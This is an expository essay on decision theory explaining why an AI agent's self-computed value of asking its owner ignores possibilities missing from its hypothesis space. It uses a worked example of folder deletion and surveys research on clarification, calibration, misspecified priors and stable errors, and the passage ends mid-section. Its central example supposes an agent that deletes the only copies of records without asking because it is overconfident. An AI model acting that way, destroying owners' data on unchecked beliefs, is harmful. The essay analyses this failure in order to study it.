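# Why an agent's own estimate of the value of asking misses unknown unknowns

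## What an agent calculates when it decides whether to ask

An AI agent that works for a person, for example by clearing out storage or booking flights, must often choose between acting on what it already believes and stopping to ask. The standard rule in decision theory is to ask when the answer would improve the decision by enough to outweigh the burden of asking. The agent cannot observe that improvement in advance, so it has to estimate it from its own beliefs. An agent that is nearly certain of something false will therefore expect an answer to help very little, and will go ahead without asking in the cases where an answer would have helped most.

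### Beliefs, payoffs and two kinds of ignorance

A decision problem starts from a set of states, the ways the world might be. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth takes this set to contain every world that is possible from the agent's point of view, so the set depends on what the agent considers possible. The hypothesis space is the set of descriptions of the world to which the agent gives any probability. The agent's probabilities are called its prior before an answer arrives and its posterior afterwards. A Bayesian agent updates by conditionalization, which means it multiplies the probability of each state by how likely the answer would be in that state, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

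Each action has a payoff, or utility, in each state. An action's expected utility is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by the agent's probability for that state. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

A known unknown is a question that the agent recognises as open. For example, the agent may not know whether a folder holds a copy or live data, but both possibilities are in its hypothesis space, so it can assign each a probability and calculate the value of finding out which is true. An unknown unknown is a possibility that matters to the decision but is missing from the agent's hypothesis space. The agent assigns it no probability, not even a low one, and so leaves it out of the calculation.

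### The value of an answer

Write b(s) for the agent's probability of state s, and u(a, s) for the payoff of action a in that state. Acting now is worth the expected utility of the best single action:

V(b) = maxₐ Σₛ b(s) u(a, s)

Suppose that somebody who is always right will name the true state before the agent acts. Gross, in *Value of Information*, a lecture for engineering students, likens such an expert to a clairvoyant. The agent could then fit its action to the state, and the gain it expects from this is the value of perfect information:

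Value of perfect information = Σₛ b(s) maxₐ u(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ b(s) u(a, s)

The left-hand term is the expected payoff when the agent takes the best action for each state, and the right-hand term is the expected payoff of the best action it can choose now.

Real answers are often vaguer than that, or sometimes wrong. For these the agent considers each possible answer y, finds the posterior it would then hold and the best action under that posterior, and averages over the answers:

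Value of an imperfect answer = Σ p(y) V(b given y) − V(b), summed over the answers y

Neth gives the example of a race between two horses. A bet on the winner gains one dollar and a bet on the loser costs two. The bettor thinks the horses are equally likely to win, so the best choice for now is not to bet. A weather report would help, because one horse has a three-in-four chance of winning in rain and the other has the same chance in sunshine. The bettor thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely. With either forecast, a bet on the favoured horse has an expected payoff of a quarter of a dollar, so the report is worth a quarter of a dollar.

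The calculated value of asking is the expected gain from asking, computed using the agent's own probabilities. The actual value is the same gain computed using the true frequencies, given what the agent would do without asking. An agent that weighs the calculated value against the drawbacks of asking is relying on that value being close to the actual one.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, as the agent itself calculates it. This seems to favour asking. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs the argument and lists its forerunners, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a proof in Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

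The proof needs one piece of notation. Let g(y, a) be Σₛ b(s) p(y | s) u(a, s), the share of action a's expected utility that comes from the cases in which the answer is y. With both sums running over the answers, it takes two lines:

1. Acting now is worth maxₐ Σ g(y, a), and acting after the answer is worth Σ maxₐ g(y, a).
2. For each answer, the best action scores at least as much as the action that looked best beforehand, so the sum of the maxima is at least the maximum of the sums.

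The two are equal when a single action is best whatever the answer turns out to be. Otherwise the answer has a positive value.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, identifies assumptions behind the proof. Asking must not itself change the world, as testing a match by lighting it does. The agent must also be certain that it will conditionalize on the answer and then choose the best action. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who updates perfectly and then picks the worst option, so knowing more doesn't help him. Neth adds that the proof depends on the agent's certainty, whether or not the agent actually updates well. If an agent gives some probability to mishandling the answer, maximizing expected utility can require it to turn down free information.

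For a rule about asking, though, the words "by the agent's own lights" are the more serious restriction. The philosopher Janina Hosiasson had already separated actual gains from expected gains in 1931. Torsell finds two arguments in her paper. The first concludes that a bettor with more evidence actually gains at least as much, but it assumes that the bettor's probabilities equal the true frequencies. The second drops this assumption, so its conclusion is only about the gains the bettor expects. Good's theorem is of this weaker kind. It guarantees that the calculated value of a free answer is never negative, but it doesn't limit how far that value can be from the actual one.

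Letting the agent read the answer before estimating its value does not help either. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) describes a case in which a true statement raises a reader's probability for some event from 0.1 to 0.4. A further fact, which the reader has not seen, would have lowered it to 0.2, so the reader values the statement using incomplete beliefs.

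### The deletion example

An agent is clearing out old folders and can either delete or archive each one. Deleting is best if the contents are a copy of something stored elsewhere, but does serious damage if a running service uses them. Archiving is safe but a little less useful than deleting a copy.

| | Contents are a copy | A service uses the contents |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | +10 | −90 |
| Archive | +6 | +6 |
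| Agent's probability | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The agent can also ask the owner, who gives a complete and true answer. Asking reduces the agent's payoff by 1, to account for the owner's time and the delay.

Deleting now is worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 90 = 9.90, well above the 6 for archiving. If the agent asks, it will delete the folder if it is a copy and archive it if it is in use, which is worth 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 6 = 9.996. The calculated value of asking is the difference, 0.096, which is less than a tenth of the penalty for asking, so the agent deletes the folder without asking.

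If the agent's probabilities are right, deleting without asking is the correct decision. Suppose one folder in a thousand is in use. An agent that deletes them all gains 9,990 and loses 90, which leaves 9,900. An agent that asks about every folder gains 9,996 but loses 1,000 for asking, which leaves 8,996. It also asks the owner 999 unnecessary questions, meaning questions whose answers don't change what it does. An agent that makes this calculation is appealing because it spares people a long series of confirmation boxes.

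With the same payoffs, the agent asks only if its probability that a service uses the folder is between about 0.0104 and 0.75. Below 0.04, it prefers deleting to archiving, and a true answer is worth 96 times the probability. That value exceeds the asking cost of 1 once the probability passes about 0.0104, roughly ten times what this agent believes. Above 0.04, the agent archives by default, and an answer helps only if it frees the agent to delete. Above 0.75, that is too unlikely to justify the cost of asking.

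An unreliable owner reduces the calculated value of asking. Suppose the owner gives the right answer nine times in ten, whether or not a service uses the folder. If the owner says one does, the agent raises its probability that the folder is in use from 0.001 to about 0.009. This is still below the 0.04 threshold, so the agent would delete the folder anyway. Both answers lead to the same action, so the calculated value of asking is exactly zero. A warning could stop the deletion only if the owner were right more than about 97.7 per cent of the time.

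All of these figures come from the two probabilities in the bottom row of the table, so none of them would include a third state that the agent had not listed.

### The calculation in current agents

Developers now build this calculation into language-model agents. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, a 2026 paper on the timing of clarification, treats a mid-task question as a special case of the value-of-information problem. The paper traces that problem to Dennis Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966, and names several recent systems in the same line of work.

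*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system in detail. Its agent serves a user whose request leaves something out, and the states are the things the user might want or the illnesses a patient might have. The agent shows a language model these candidates and the conversation so far, and prompts it for the probability of each candidate. The model then proposes a few questions (five in the guessing games), each with a closed set of possible replies, and predicts how the user would answer each question if each candidate were the true one. The agent weights these predictions by the candidates' current probabilities to get the probability of each reply. For each possible reply, it adds the reply to the conversation, prompts the model for new probabilities, and calculates how much the best action would then be worth. It averages these values over the replies,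 then subtracts the value of acting now and a penalty for asking. If the best question still has a positive value, the agent asks it and repeats the procedure with the real reply. It acts once no question has a positive value or it has reached its limit on questions.

Good's proof assumes that the new probabilities follow from the old ones by conditionalization. Here the model estimates the new probabilities afresh, so the two sets may be inconsistent. The guarantee that a free answer has non-negative value therefore does not strictly apply.

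Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash on four tasks. In a game of twenty questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1. In a diagnosis task based on real conversations between doctors and patients, it had to identify one of 15 diseases for a reward of 10. In the third task, it had to predict which of three flights a user would choose, given five earlier choices. In the fourth, it shopped online from requests with details such as size or colour removed. They compared the method with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model judge whether it had enough information, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold.

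The paper reports that the method matched or beat the best tuned rival in 18 of 20 conditions. One dialogue from the diagnosis task shows why it can do better than a confidence threshold. After nine questions the model was 90 per cent confident of irritable bowel syndrome, which was the wrong diagnosis. A threshold of 0.9 would have ended the conversation there. But another question had a calculated value of 0.70, against a penalty of 0.05 for asking it, because a correct diagnosis was worth 10 and other diseases still had some probability. The agent kept asking, and after thirteen questions its diagnosis had changed to constipation.

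The margins are less uniform than the headline figure suggests. On the two guessing games together, with GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01 per question, the method scored 14.14 and the best confidence threshold 11.49, but a fixed rule of twenty questions about the animal and ten about the disease scored 14.40. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, Dong and colleagues also varied the cost:

| Cost per question | Calculated value of asking | Best rival rule | Difference |
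|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (confidence threshold 0.9) | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (confidence threshold 0.9) | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (five questions) | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (confidence threshold 0.5) | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) | −0.96 |

The last row is odd because the method asks only when the expected gain is positive. Unless chance explains the result, the agent overestimated the value of its questions. Such overestimates waste some of the user's time, and they show up in the score. Dong and colleagues also found that the model's probabilities were reasonably calibrated for animals, meaning that stated confidence roughly matched the share of correct guesses, but less so for diseases.

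The experiments gave the agent less opportunity to make the opposite error, failing to see a reason to ask. In both guessing games, the prompt lists every candidate, so the true animal or disease is in the hypothesis space from the start. The experiments are a fair test of how an agent handles known unknowns, but they contain no unknown unknowns.

Other agents of 2026 have to draw up the list themselves. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* introduces a method named REVOIR, in which the agent asks if and only if the value of asking, minus the burden of asking, exceeds the value of acting at once. In its test on ambiguous questions, one language model proposes five hypotheses about what the user means, scores them, and writes the candidate questions. If the model fails to propose a reading, that reading gets no score, and the chance of uncovering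 it adds nothing to the value of any question. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states the general condition for agents that offer help unprompted: an answer can have positive information value only if it changes the agent's beliefs, its permissions, or the value of its later actions. In the formula, the agent predicts those changes itself before it hears the answer.

A benchmark can calculate the value of a question using information the agent lacks. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) gives agents planning tasks in which a human operator holds some of the relevant facts. A solver with access to the true problem computes how much worse the plan can turn out if a given fact stays hidden, and the benchmark uses that figure to judge whether a question was worth asking. An agent at work has no such solver, so it has to estimate the question's value from the same beliefs that the answer might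 correct.

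## How a confident error brings the calculated value of asking to zero

Suppose some of the folders hold the only copy of old records, a kind of folder the agent never listed. No service reads them, so nothing breaks when the agent deletes one, but the records are gone for good, a loss of 1,000 to the owner. Archiving keeps them safe and is still worth 6.

| | Copy | In use | Only copy |
|---|---|---|---|
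| Delete | +10 | −90 | −1,000 |
| Archive | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| Agent's probability | 0.999 | 0.001 | not listed |
| True frequency | 0.979 | 0.001 | 0.020 |

The agent's own calculation stays as it was. It values an answer at 0.096, asking costs 1, and so it deletes. The actual value of asking uses the true frequencies instead:

1. Deleting without asking is worth 0.979 × 10 − 0.001 × 90 − 0.020 × 1,000 = 9.79 − 0.09 − 20 = −10.30 per folder.
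2. Asking, then deleting the copies and archiving everything else, is worth 0.979 × 10 + 0.001 × 6 + 0.020 × 6 = 9.79 + 0.006 + 0.12 = 9.916.
3. The actual value of asking is the difference, 9.916 + 10.30 = 20.216.

That is about 210 times the calculated value. Almost all of it, 0.020 × 1,006 = 20.12, comes from the state the agent never listed. The remaining 0.096 comes from folders in use, and the agent calculated that part correctly.

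Over a thousand folders, the agent that never asks loses 10,300. An agent that asks every time gains 9,916, or 8,916 after subtracting 1,000 for its questions. Of its thousand questions, 979 are unnecessary and 21 prevent a harmful deletion. For the agent that never asks, those 21 are missed questions, meaning unasked questions whose answers would have changed its action for the better.

An agent that knew the true frequencies would archive by default, since archiving is worth 6 and deleting is worth −10.30. An answer would then add only 9.916 − 6 = 3.916. The other 16.3 of the actual value of asking is the loss from deleting by default instead of archiving. The agent's wrong belief leads it both to choose deletion and to see no reason to check that choice.

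### A small weight and a zero weight

An agent can also be badly wrong about a state that it has listed. Let the agent add "only copy" to its list and give it a small probability w, which it takes from the probability of a copy. As long as it still prefers deleting to archiving, it calculates the value of asking as

0.096 + 1,006w

The figure 1,006 is the loss an answer avoids, the difference between −1,000 and +6. In general, if the agent gives the truth weight w and an answer would avoid a loss of L, the truth adds about wL to the calculated value of asking.

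Here the total passes the asking cost of 1 once w exceeds about 0.0009. The true frequency is 0.020, so the agent could underestimate the risk twentyfold and still ask. With w at 0.0001 it would not ask, but that can be corrected in two ways. Someone who compares the agent's probabilities with outcomes will find one folder in fifty where the agent expected one in ten thousand, and can adjust w. A higher cost of losing the records also helps, because the calculation multiplies it by w, even when w is too low. The table gives the calculated value of asking for three weights and three costs of losing the records.

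| Cost of deleting an only copy | w = 0 | w = 0.0001 | w = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.096 | 0.197 | 1.102 |
| 10,000 | 0.096 | 1.097 | 3.992 |
| 100,000 | 0.096 | 3.996 | 3.992 |

The values level off near 4 because at that point the agent archives by default, and an answer can only free it to delete.

With a weight of zero, the calculated value of asking stays at 0.096 however large the loss is. Raising the penalty for destroying records therefore has no effect, because the agent multiplies the penalty by zero or never looks it up. Better calibration of the listed probabilities doesn't help much either. The agent's figure for folders in use already matches the true frequency, and its figure for copies is off by only two percentage points, but its list has no other possibility to which it could assign those two points.

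### An answer the agent cannot use

Suppose another rule makes the agent ask anyway, and the owner replies, "This is the only copy." If that reply is impossible in both listed states, conditioning on it reduces both probabilities to zero. Rescaling them to sum to one would mean dividing zero by zero, so the agent has no posterior.

The theory in the previous section excludes this case because Neth assumes that every answer the agent might receive has a non-zero probability beforehand. Belot (2013) notes in a footnote to *Bayesian Orgulity* that it is not obvious how to define a posterior when the data rule out everything the prior allowed. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, says a predictor in this position would "go into a coma", a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Kevin Kelly. That is harmless in a large pool of predictors, where the others keep predicting, but the deletion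 agent has only its two states.

Whether asking is worthwhile depends on what the program does with the reply. It might assume that owners sometimes say odd things and treat the reply as noise. Unless it assigns the reply a probability at least 42 times higher for a folder in use than for a copy, its probability that the folder is in use stays below 0.04, and it deletes the records just after the owner has told it not to. Asking gains this program only 0.096 per folder and loses it 1. Another program might archive whenever a reply matches nothing on its list, which gains it the full 20.216 even though it has no concept of an only copy.

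That fallback works because archiving happens to be safe in all three states. Where no action is safe in every state, the agent has to enlarge its hypothesis space by adding the new state, working out what each action is worth there, and moving some probability to it from the old states. Conditionalization can't do this, because it only multiplies existing probabilities, and a probability of zero stays at zero. Gelman and Shalizi (2011) write in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that, for an agent that learns only by conditionalization, the truth must be "always already partially believed before it can become known".

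In statistical practice, people enlarge the set of hypotheses. Gelman and Shalizi give an example from research on American elections. The first model let some states lean more Republican than others but assumed that income affected voting equally in all of them. When the researchers graphed the survey responses against the fitted curves, the match was poor, so they let the effect of income vary by state. They then learned that the gap between rich and poor voters was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. Updating inside the first model could not have led to the second. Gelman and Shalizi compare this to a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another who cannot fully supervise it. The scientist builds a "Bayesian agent" that is certain one of its hypotheses is exactly true, but does not share that certainty.

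### Why the agent expects to be right

Several theorems show that standard Bayesian reasoning does not allow an agent to give any probability to being persistently wrong. An agent that could do so might be able to protect itself by asking more often for that reason alone.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid considered a forecaster who predicts tomorrow's weather each day and knows how all his earlier forecasts turned out. His probabilities are coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability and so never commit him to a set of bets that must lose money. A critic may test him on any days, as long as the critic chooses each day before its outcome is known. Dawid proved that, if the test goes on forever, the forecaster is certain that his average forecast for the chosen days and the share of those days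 on which the predicted event occurs will converge.

The proof relies on each forecast being the forecaster's best estimate given everything he knows, including his past mistakes. He therefore expects each new error to be zero on average. When he gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, he expects three wet days in ten, when his forecast is 70 points too low, and seven dry ones, when it is 30 points too high, so the errors cancel. Over enough days, he expects his average error to approach zero.

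In Dawid's temperature example, a forecaster names a median each day, which is a temperature he thinks tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. By his own probabilities, the results are like tosses of a fair coin. If the maximum exceeds his median on 80 days out of 100, he must regard this as a fluke with a probability of less than one in a billion, even if everyone else can see that he guesses too low.

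Dawid shows that a coherent forecaster cannot correct his probabilities by recalibrating them. If events that he rates at 30 per cent happen 20 per cent of the time, he cannot read his 30 as 20, because he already knew his record when he arrived at 30 per cent. He would be giving the same event two different probabilities on the same information.

Dawid took the result as evidence against coherence as a complete account of rationality. He was persuaded by a version of what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, which forbids giving a probability of zero to anything that might really happen. Poor calibration might happen, yet a coherent forecaster gives it a probability of zero. The statistician Joseph Kadane was less troubled. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, he pointed out that the theorem is about an infinite future, so no finite run of bad forecasts contradicts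 it. He also doubted that anyone could state such a complete set of probabilities, since that would mean anticipating every future observation and discovery and deciding in advance how to respond to each. Kadane's first point limits what the theorem shows about an agent at work. A coherent agent can still be quite unsure about the next folder, or the next thousand. But it gives permanent bias a probability of zero, so that possibility can't be a reason to ask.

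According to Gelman and Shalizi's summary of another theorem, which Joseph Doob published in 1949, a Bayesian agent is certain that its posterior will concentrate on the true hypothesis as data accumulate. The theorem requires, in substance, that the truth lie within the range of the prior and that the data be rich enough for some method to find it. A misspecified model fails the first condition because its hypothesis space does not contain the true description of the world. An agent using such a model cannot tell that the condition fails, so it still applies the theorem and gives zero probability to the data that would lead it astray.

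Gelman and Shalizi also describe where such an agent's beliefs go instead. Let d(θ) measure how much worse hypothesis θ predicts the data, per observation, than the true source would, and let d* be the smallest such value in the hypothesis space. After n observations, the weight of θ is roughly

prior weight of θ × exp{−n (d(θ) − d*)}

so belief concentrates on the hypotheses that fit the data best among those available. If several fit equally well, it can alternate between them forever. Gelman and Shalizi say that the effect on the quantities of interest can be anything from nothing to severe, and the deletion example shows both ends of that range. If the agent records every lost archive as a folder in use, its estimate for that state rises towards 0.021, and it values an answer at about 2.0. That is a tenth of the actual value but enough to make it ask. If nobody reports the lost records,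 it counts those folders as copies, stays at 0.096 and never asks.

Belot argues that theorems like Doob's are an embarrassment to Bayesians. In his main example, an observer sees an endless string of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the whole string has some property, such as being periodic (repeating one block of digits forever). The observer succeeds if his probability for "periodic" eventually settles on the correct side of one half. Belot calls the strings on which a prior does not succeed its failure set, and shows that every prior has an infinite one. If the observer never makes up his mind for good, an adversary can show him a repeating pattern until he thinks "periodic" more likely than not, then break the pattern until he thinks it less likely, and so on forever. If instead he does make up his mind after some finite string, that string has both periodic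 and non-periodic continuations, and he is wrong about one kind.

Yet every prior assigns probability zero to the set of strings on which it fails. Patching the prior doesn't fix this. When the failure set is small enough to list, Belot moves a little probability from elsewhere onto the strings in it. The new prior succeeds on all of them but fails on infinitely many strings that the old one got right, and it assigns probability zero to these too.

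Belot also claims that failure is typical, in a topological sense, for open-minded observers, and other philosophers and statisticians dispute this. Kadane, Schervish and colleagues reply in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that his standard is self-defeating, because it demands extreme prior opinions about long-run frequencies. *Pride and Probability* finds that convergence is typical for several natural classes of problem, but that every sufficiently complex class includes problems for which it is not. *Bayesian Humility* (2022) instead drops countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. An agent that does without this rule may doubt that it will reach the truth. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) objects that it is problematic to call such opinions modest when they leave a positive probability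 of deception. The dispute matters less for a rule about asking than for the theory of rationality, because an agent that uses ordinary probabilities rates its own long-run failure at zero whether failure is common or rare.

### Would a wide enough prior solve it?

If the trouble comes from states with zero weight, the natural reply is to give everything some weight. The most ambitious version is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. Sterkenburg explains it through a predictor that mixes all computable hypotheses, meaning all those whose probabilities some computer program could calculate. Each hypothesis μᵢ gets a positive weight wᵢ, and the mixture's probability for a string of observations x is

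ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ μᵢ(x)

A strong argument for the mixture is that its predictions converge on the correct probabilities whichever computable hypothesis is true. Its loss is also bounded on every finite string. A predictor's log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Since ξ(x) is at least wᵢ μᵢ(x), the mixture's total loss exceeds that of predictor i by at most −log wᵢ. An agent with such a prior would have no unknown unknowns among computable possibilities. Its list would include "only copy", and any fault would come from giving a possibility too little weight.

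But no computer can run this predictor. Sterkenburg gives a short form of Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a string by always choosing a next digit that the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. A computer can generate this string by running the predictor, so the string is a computable pattern, and the predictor never learns it. Any agent that people can build will therefore fail to learn some computable pattern.

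Solomonoff and Leonid Levin developed a version that a computer can approximate in the limit. But an agent has to act at some point, so it must decide when to stop improving the approximation. Sterkenburg notes that if it stops by a computable rule, the resulting predictor is no longer universal. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, adds that two standard defences of the approach conflict. One is that universal priors built on different computers come to agree as data accumulate, and the other is that computable approximations exist, but these approximations do not always come to agree.

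Even the ideal version can be slow. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes the usual weighting, which gives a hypothesis weight 2^(−K) if its shortest program is K bits long. In the deletion example, the agent asks only if the weight exceeds about 0.0009, so a single hypothesis about sole copies would need a program of at most ten bits, little more than one letter of text. Several hypotheses could add up to more, and a computer built to favour the idea of irreplaceable records would give it a shorter program. The choice of computer would then take the place of somebody's foresight. Evidence can raise a low weight, but Leike and Hutter point out that the guarantee is weak for short runs. On a string without randomness, the predictor makes at most about K errors, so if K is larger than the number of decisions the agent will ever make, the bound doesn't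 rule out an error on every one.

Leike and Hutter also show that an agent can give positive weight to every computable environment and still never try anything new. They study AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which combines a universal prior with maximizing expected reward. For any computable policy, such as "never ask", they construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but permanently stops giving reward after the first departure from it. A universal prior can give this environment a very large share of the weight. Until the agent departs from the policy, the environment makes the same predictions as the normal mixture, so nothing the agent sees can change that share. With rewards between 0 and 1, one such prior makes the agent about 95 per cent sure that asking would end all future reward. The agent therefore values asking at less than 0.05, and it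 never asks as long as it expects more than 0.05 from carrying on.

Leike and Hutter designed this prior to make the agent fail, so it does not show that a typical wide prior would do the same. But *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows more generally that, with any positive prior, an agent that maximizes expected reward explores too little to be sure of eventually behaving optimally in every environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the problem and suggests reducing it by adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a time as if that hypothesis were true. This changes how the agent chooses actions but not its prior.

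### Doubts about one's own prior

A less ambitious reply is to let the agent doubt its own probabilities. Suppose it is 70 per cent confident that one folder in a thousand is in use, and gives 30 per cent to the possibility that one in twenty is, because somebody has moved services onto old storage. Its overall probability that the folder is in use becomes 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.0157. The calculated value of asking rises from 0.096 to about 1.5, and the agent asks. This kind of doubt can correct overconfidence when the agent gives some small weight to the truth, so a designer who suspects that an agent's estimates are too firm has good reason to include it.

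Adding levels of doubt about the prior can't create a state that is missing at every level. If the agent weights several candidate priors bₖ by qₖ, its overall probability for a state s is Σ qₖ bₖ(s). When every candidate gives "only copy" a probability of zero, the average is also zero, and another level of doubt only averages more zeros. At each level, the agent chooses from a list that somebody wrote. Reserving some weight for "none of the above" avoids the zero, but the agent then needs to know how likely its data would be if none of its hypotheses were true, and Gelman and Shalizi warn that this is no small technical matter.

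Neth argues that an agent should allow for failures in its own updating, partly because of regularity, the principle that every consistent possibility deserves a positive probability. But he also notes that an agent may have given zero probability to a failure it did not foresee.

Dawid's theorem still applies if the agent adds levels of priors, because a prior over priors is itself a coherent prior. The agent that holds it is therefore certain of being calibrated. Dawid left open whether any coherent prior would let an agent take full account of its own record and never become miscalibrated, and Oakes (1985) proved that none would.

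Dawid saw no difficulty for somebody outside the system. His example is a statistical program that turns a patient's symptoms into probabilities for a diagnosis. Its users rely on it only while it seems to work, and they modify or discard it once its predictions clearly conflict with the facts. He thought a forecaster should treat his own probabilities as provisional too, even though this means giving up coherence. He added that nobody could guarantee the replacement would perform better.

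## Why more experience can leave the error in place

An agent may not correct a confident error before the error does much damage, even if it clears thousands of folders and so has many chances to discover that it is wrong. One reason comes from a theorem that Robert Berk published in 1966, which describes where a Bayesian agent's beliefs end up when none of its listed hypotheses is true.

### Settling on the nearest wrong hypothesis

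The theorem measures how far a hypothesis is from the truth by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the world produces observation x with probability f(x), and the hypothesis gives it probability m(x), the divergence is

D(f ‖ m) = Σ f(x) log [f(x) / m(x)]

This is zero when the two agree on every observation, and it grows as the hypothesis assigns less probability to what really happens. It is the quantity d in the previous section's formula for the weight of a hypothesis. Berk's theorem is the result described there, that belief concentrates on the nearest listed hypothesis. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, state the theorem for passive learning, where the learner does not choose its data.

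Confidence therefore grows even if the nearest hypothesis is a poor one. The agent from the previous section gives 70 per cent to the possibility that one folder in a thousand is in use, and 30 per cent to one in twenty. It values an answer at about 1.5, so it asks. Suppose it moves to a busier server where the true rate is 12 in a thousand, and first reads a log of 2,000 earlier deletions, which caused 24 outages. The lower rate predicts 2 outages and the higher one 100. Their divergences from the truth are 0.0189 and 0.0216, so the lower rate is slightly nearer, and by the end of the log the agent favours it by 565 to 1. Its calculated value of asking drops to about 0.10, so it stops asking. The actual value is 96 × 0.012 = 1.15, and the log contained twelve times as many outages as the agent's favoured hypothesis predicts.

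The divergence also measures only how well a hypothesis fits the data the agent receives. Suppose the log on the original server records outages but not lost archives. The lower rate then predicts the log perfectly, although deleting a folder loses the owner 10.30 on average. If the agent starts with the same doubts, its calculated value of asking falls below the cost of 1 after only twelve uneventful deletions.

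### Ignoring the evidence

In that example, the log lacks the evidence the agent needs. In *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023) explain how an error can persist even when the evidence against it is freely available. They are economists writing about people, but their argument applies to any agent that uses its own model to decide what to track.

The agent has every advantage except the right model. It can see how each option would have turned out, including the ones it didn't choose, and it can look up old data at any time. Attention takes almost no effort. The analysis covers only errors that an agent with full attention would eventually discover.

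A sufficient attentional strategy is a rule for what to notice and how to act on it that, according to the agent's own model, does at least as well as any other. When payoffs don't depend on the past, this means

maxₐ E[u(a, y) | n(h)] = maxₐ E[u(a, y) | h]

where h is the full history, n(h) is the part the agent notices, y is the outcome, and the agent's model supplies both expectations. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues concentrate on minimal strategies, which discard everything the agent considers useless. They then compare how probable the noticed data are under the agent's model and under the true one. If the ratio of the first probability to the second can fall to zero as data accumulate, the agent will eventually realise that something is wrong. Otherwise the error is attentionally stable.

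Their main example is a patient who often catches colds and wonders whether a medicine is worth buying. Suppose a quick recovery is worth 10, the medicine costs 1, and 60 per cent of colds clear up quickly with or without it. The patient is certain that only 20 per cent do so without it, but is unsure how well it works. He therefore counts his quick recoveries when he takes the medicine and ignores what happens when he doesn't. The rate settles at 60 per cent, one of the figures he had thought possible. He concludes that each dose gains him 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3, when it loses him 1. He could have discovered his mistake from untreated colds, his own or a friend's, but he thought he already knew how often those cleared up quickly.

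The deletion agent can fail in the same way. Suppose owners send requests to restore their lost records, and the requests pile up in a folder the agent can read. The agent's model doesn't include the possibility that a record is the only copy, so it sees no use for the requests. More storage or better search would not help. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues prove that a stable error remains stable even if the agent is given the complete history at every step. They also show that any error can survive if the agent can hand its decisions to a procedure that is optimal according to the agent's model, because the agent then has no need to look at the data.

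Some agents do discover their error through what the paper calls incidental learning, when they track data to answer one question and the data don't fit any answer they had considered. In another of the paper's examples, a bagel seller believes a low price is best when demand is weak and a high price when it is strong, but the high price is always better. If she knows demand is weak, she charges the low price, earns what she expected at that price, and never studies how the high price would sell. If she doesn't know the state of demand, she has to study sales at both prices, and she sees that the figures don't fit her model.

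True information can thus leave an error in place if it settles a question that the agent would otherwise have investigated. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues cite an experiment by Esponda and colleagues (2022) that fits this prediction. Participants made repeated forecasts with plentiful feedback, and those who received some of the true parameters at the start were less likely to use the feedback to correct their neglect of base rates. But information can also expose an error when it contradicts what the agent would have concluded. If the seller attributes odd sales figures to fluctuating demand, learning that demand is constant rules out that explanation.

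An agent that overlooks something relevant tends to keep overlooking it. In a setting that doesn't change, a patient can go on thinking that colds never clear up quickly without medicine, or not realising that antibiotics work only on some infections, whatever his goals are. In either case, he has no reason to record the facts that would correct him. An agent is less likely to keep drawing a needless distinction. Someone who suspects that a miracle oil works better for some people than for others has a reason to record who used it and what happened, and will eventually see from those records that it works for nobody.

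Larger errors can also last longer than smaller ones. Suppose half of all untreated colds clear up quickly. A patient who is sure that none do will never count them. A patient who thinks the share is either an eighth or a quarter is closer to the truth, and if the difference matters to his decision, he will keep count and find that both figures are wrong. Harmful errors can also persist. For any of the wrong models they study, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues can construct a situation in which the error lasts and does as much harm as they like. This is possible because the agent ignores data it thinks are not useful, and it can be wrong about that, just as it can be wrong about the value of asking.

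Their result depends on the agent giving the truth a weight of exactly zero. An agent that gave it any positive weight would notice its error in the long run, though they assume that this agent also pays full attention to anything that might prove useful. They acknowledge that their model leaves out people's tendency to notice some startling things for no practical reason. A program that stores only the fields its designers selected may lack even this chance to discover its error.

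### Actions that hide the evidence

An agent at work usually sees the results of the action it took and not of the alternatives. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, study this case with agents that hold beliefs about cause and effect. They define a steady state as a pair of beliefs and an action that meets two conditions:

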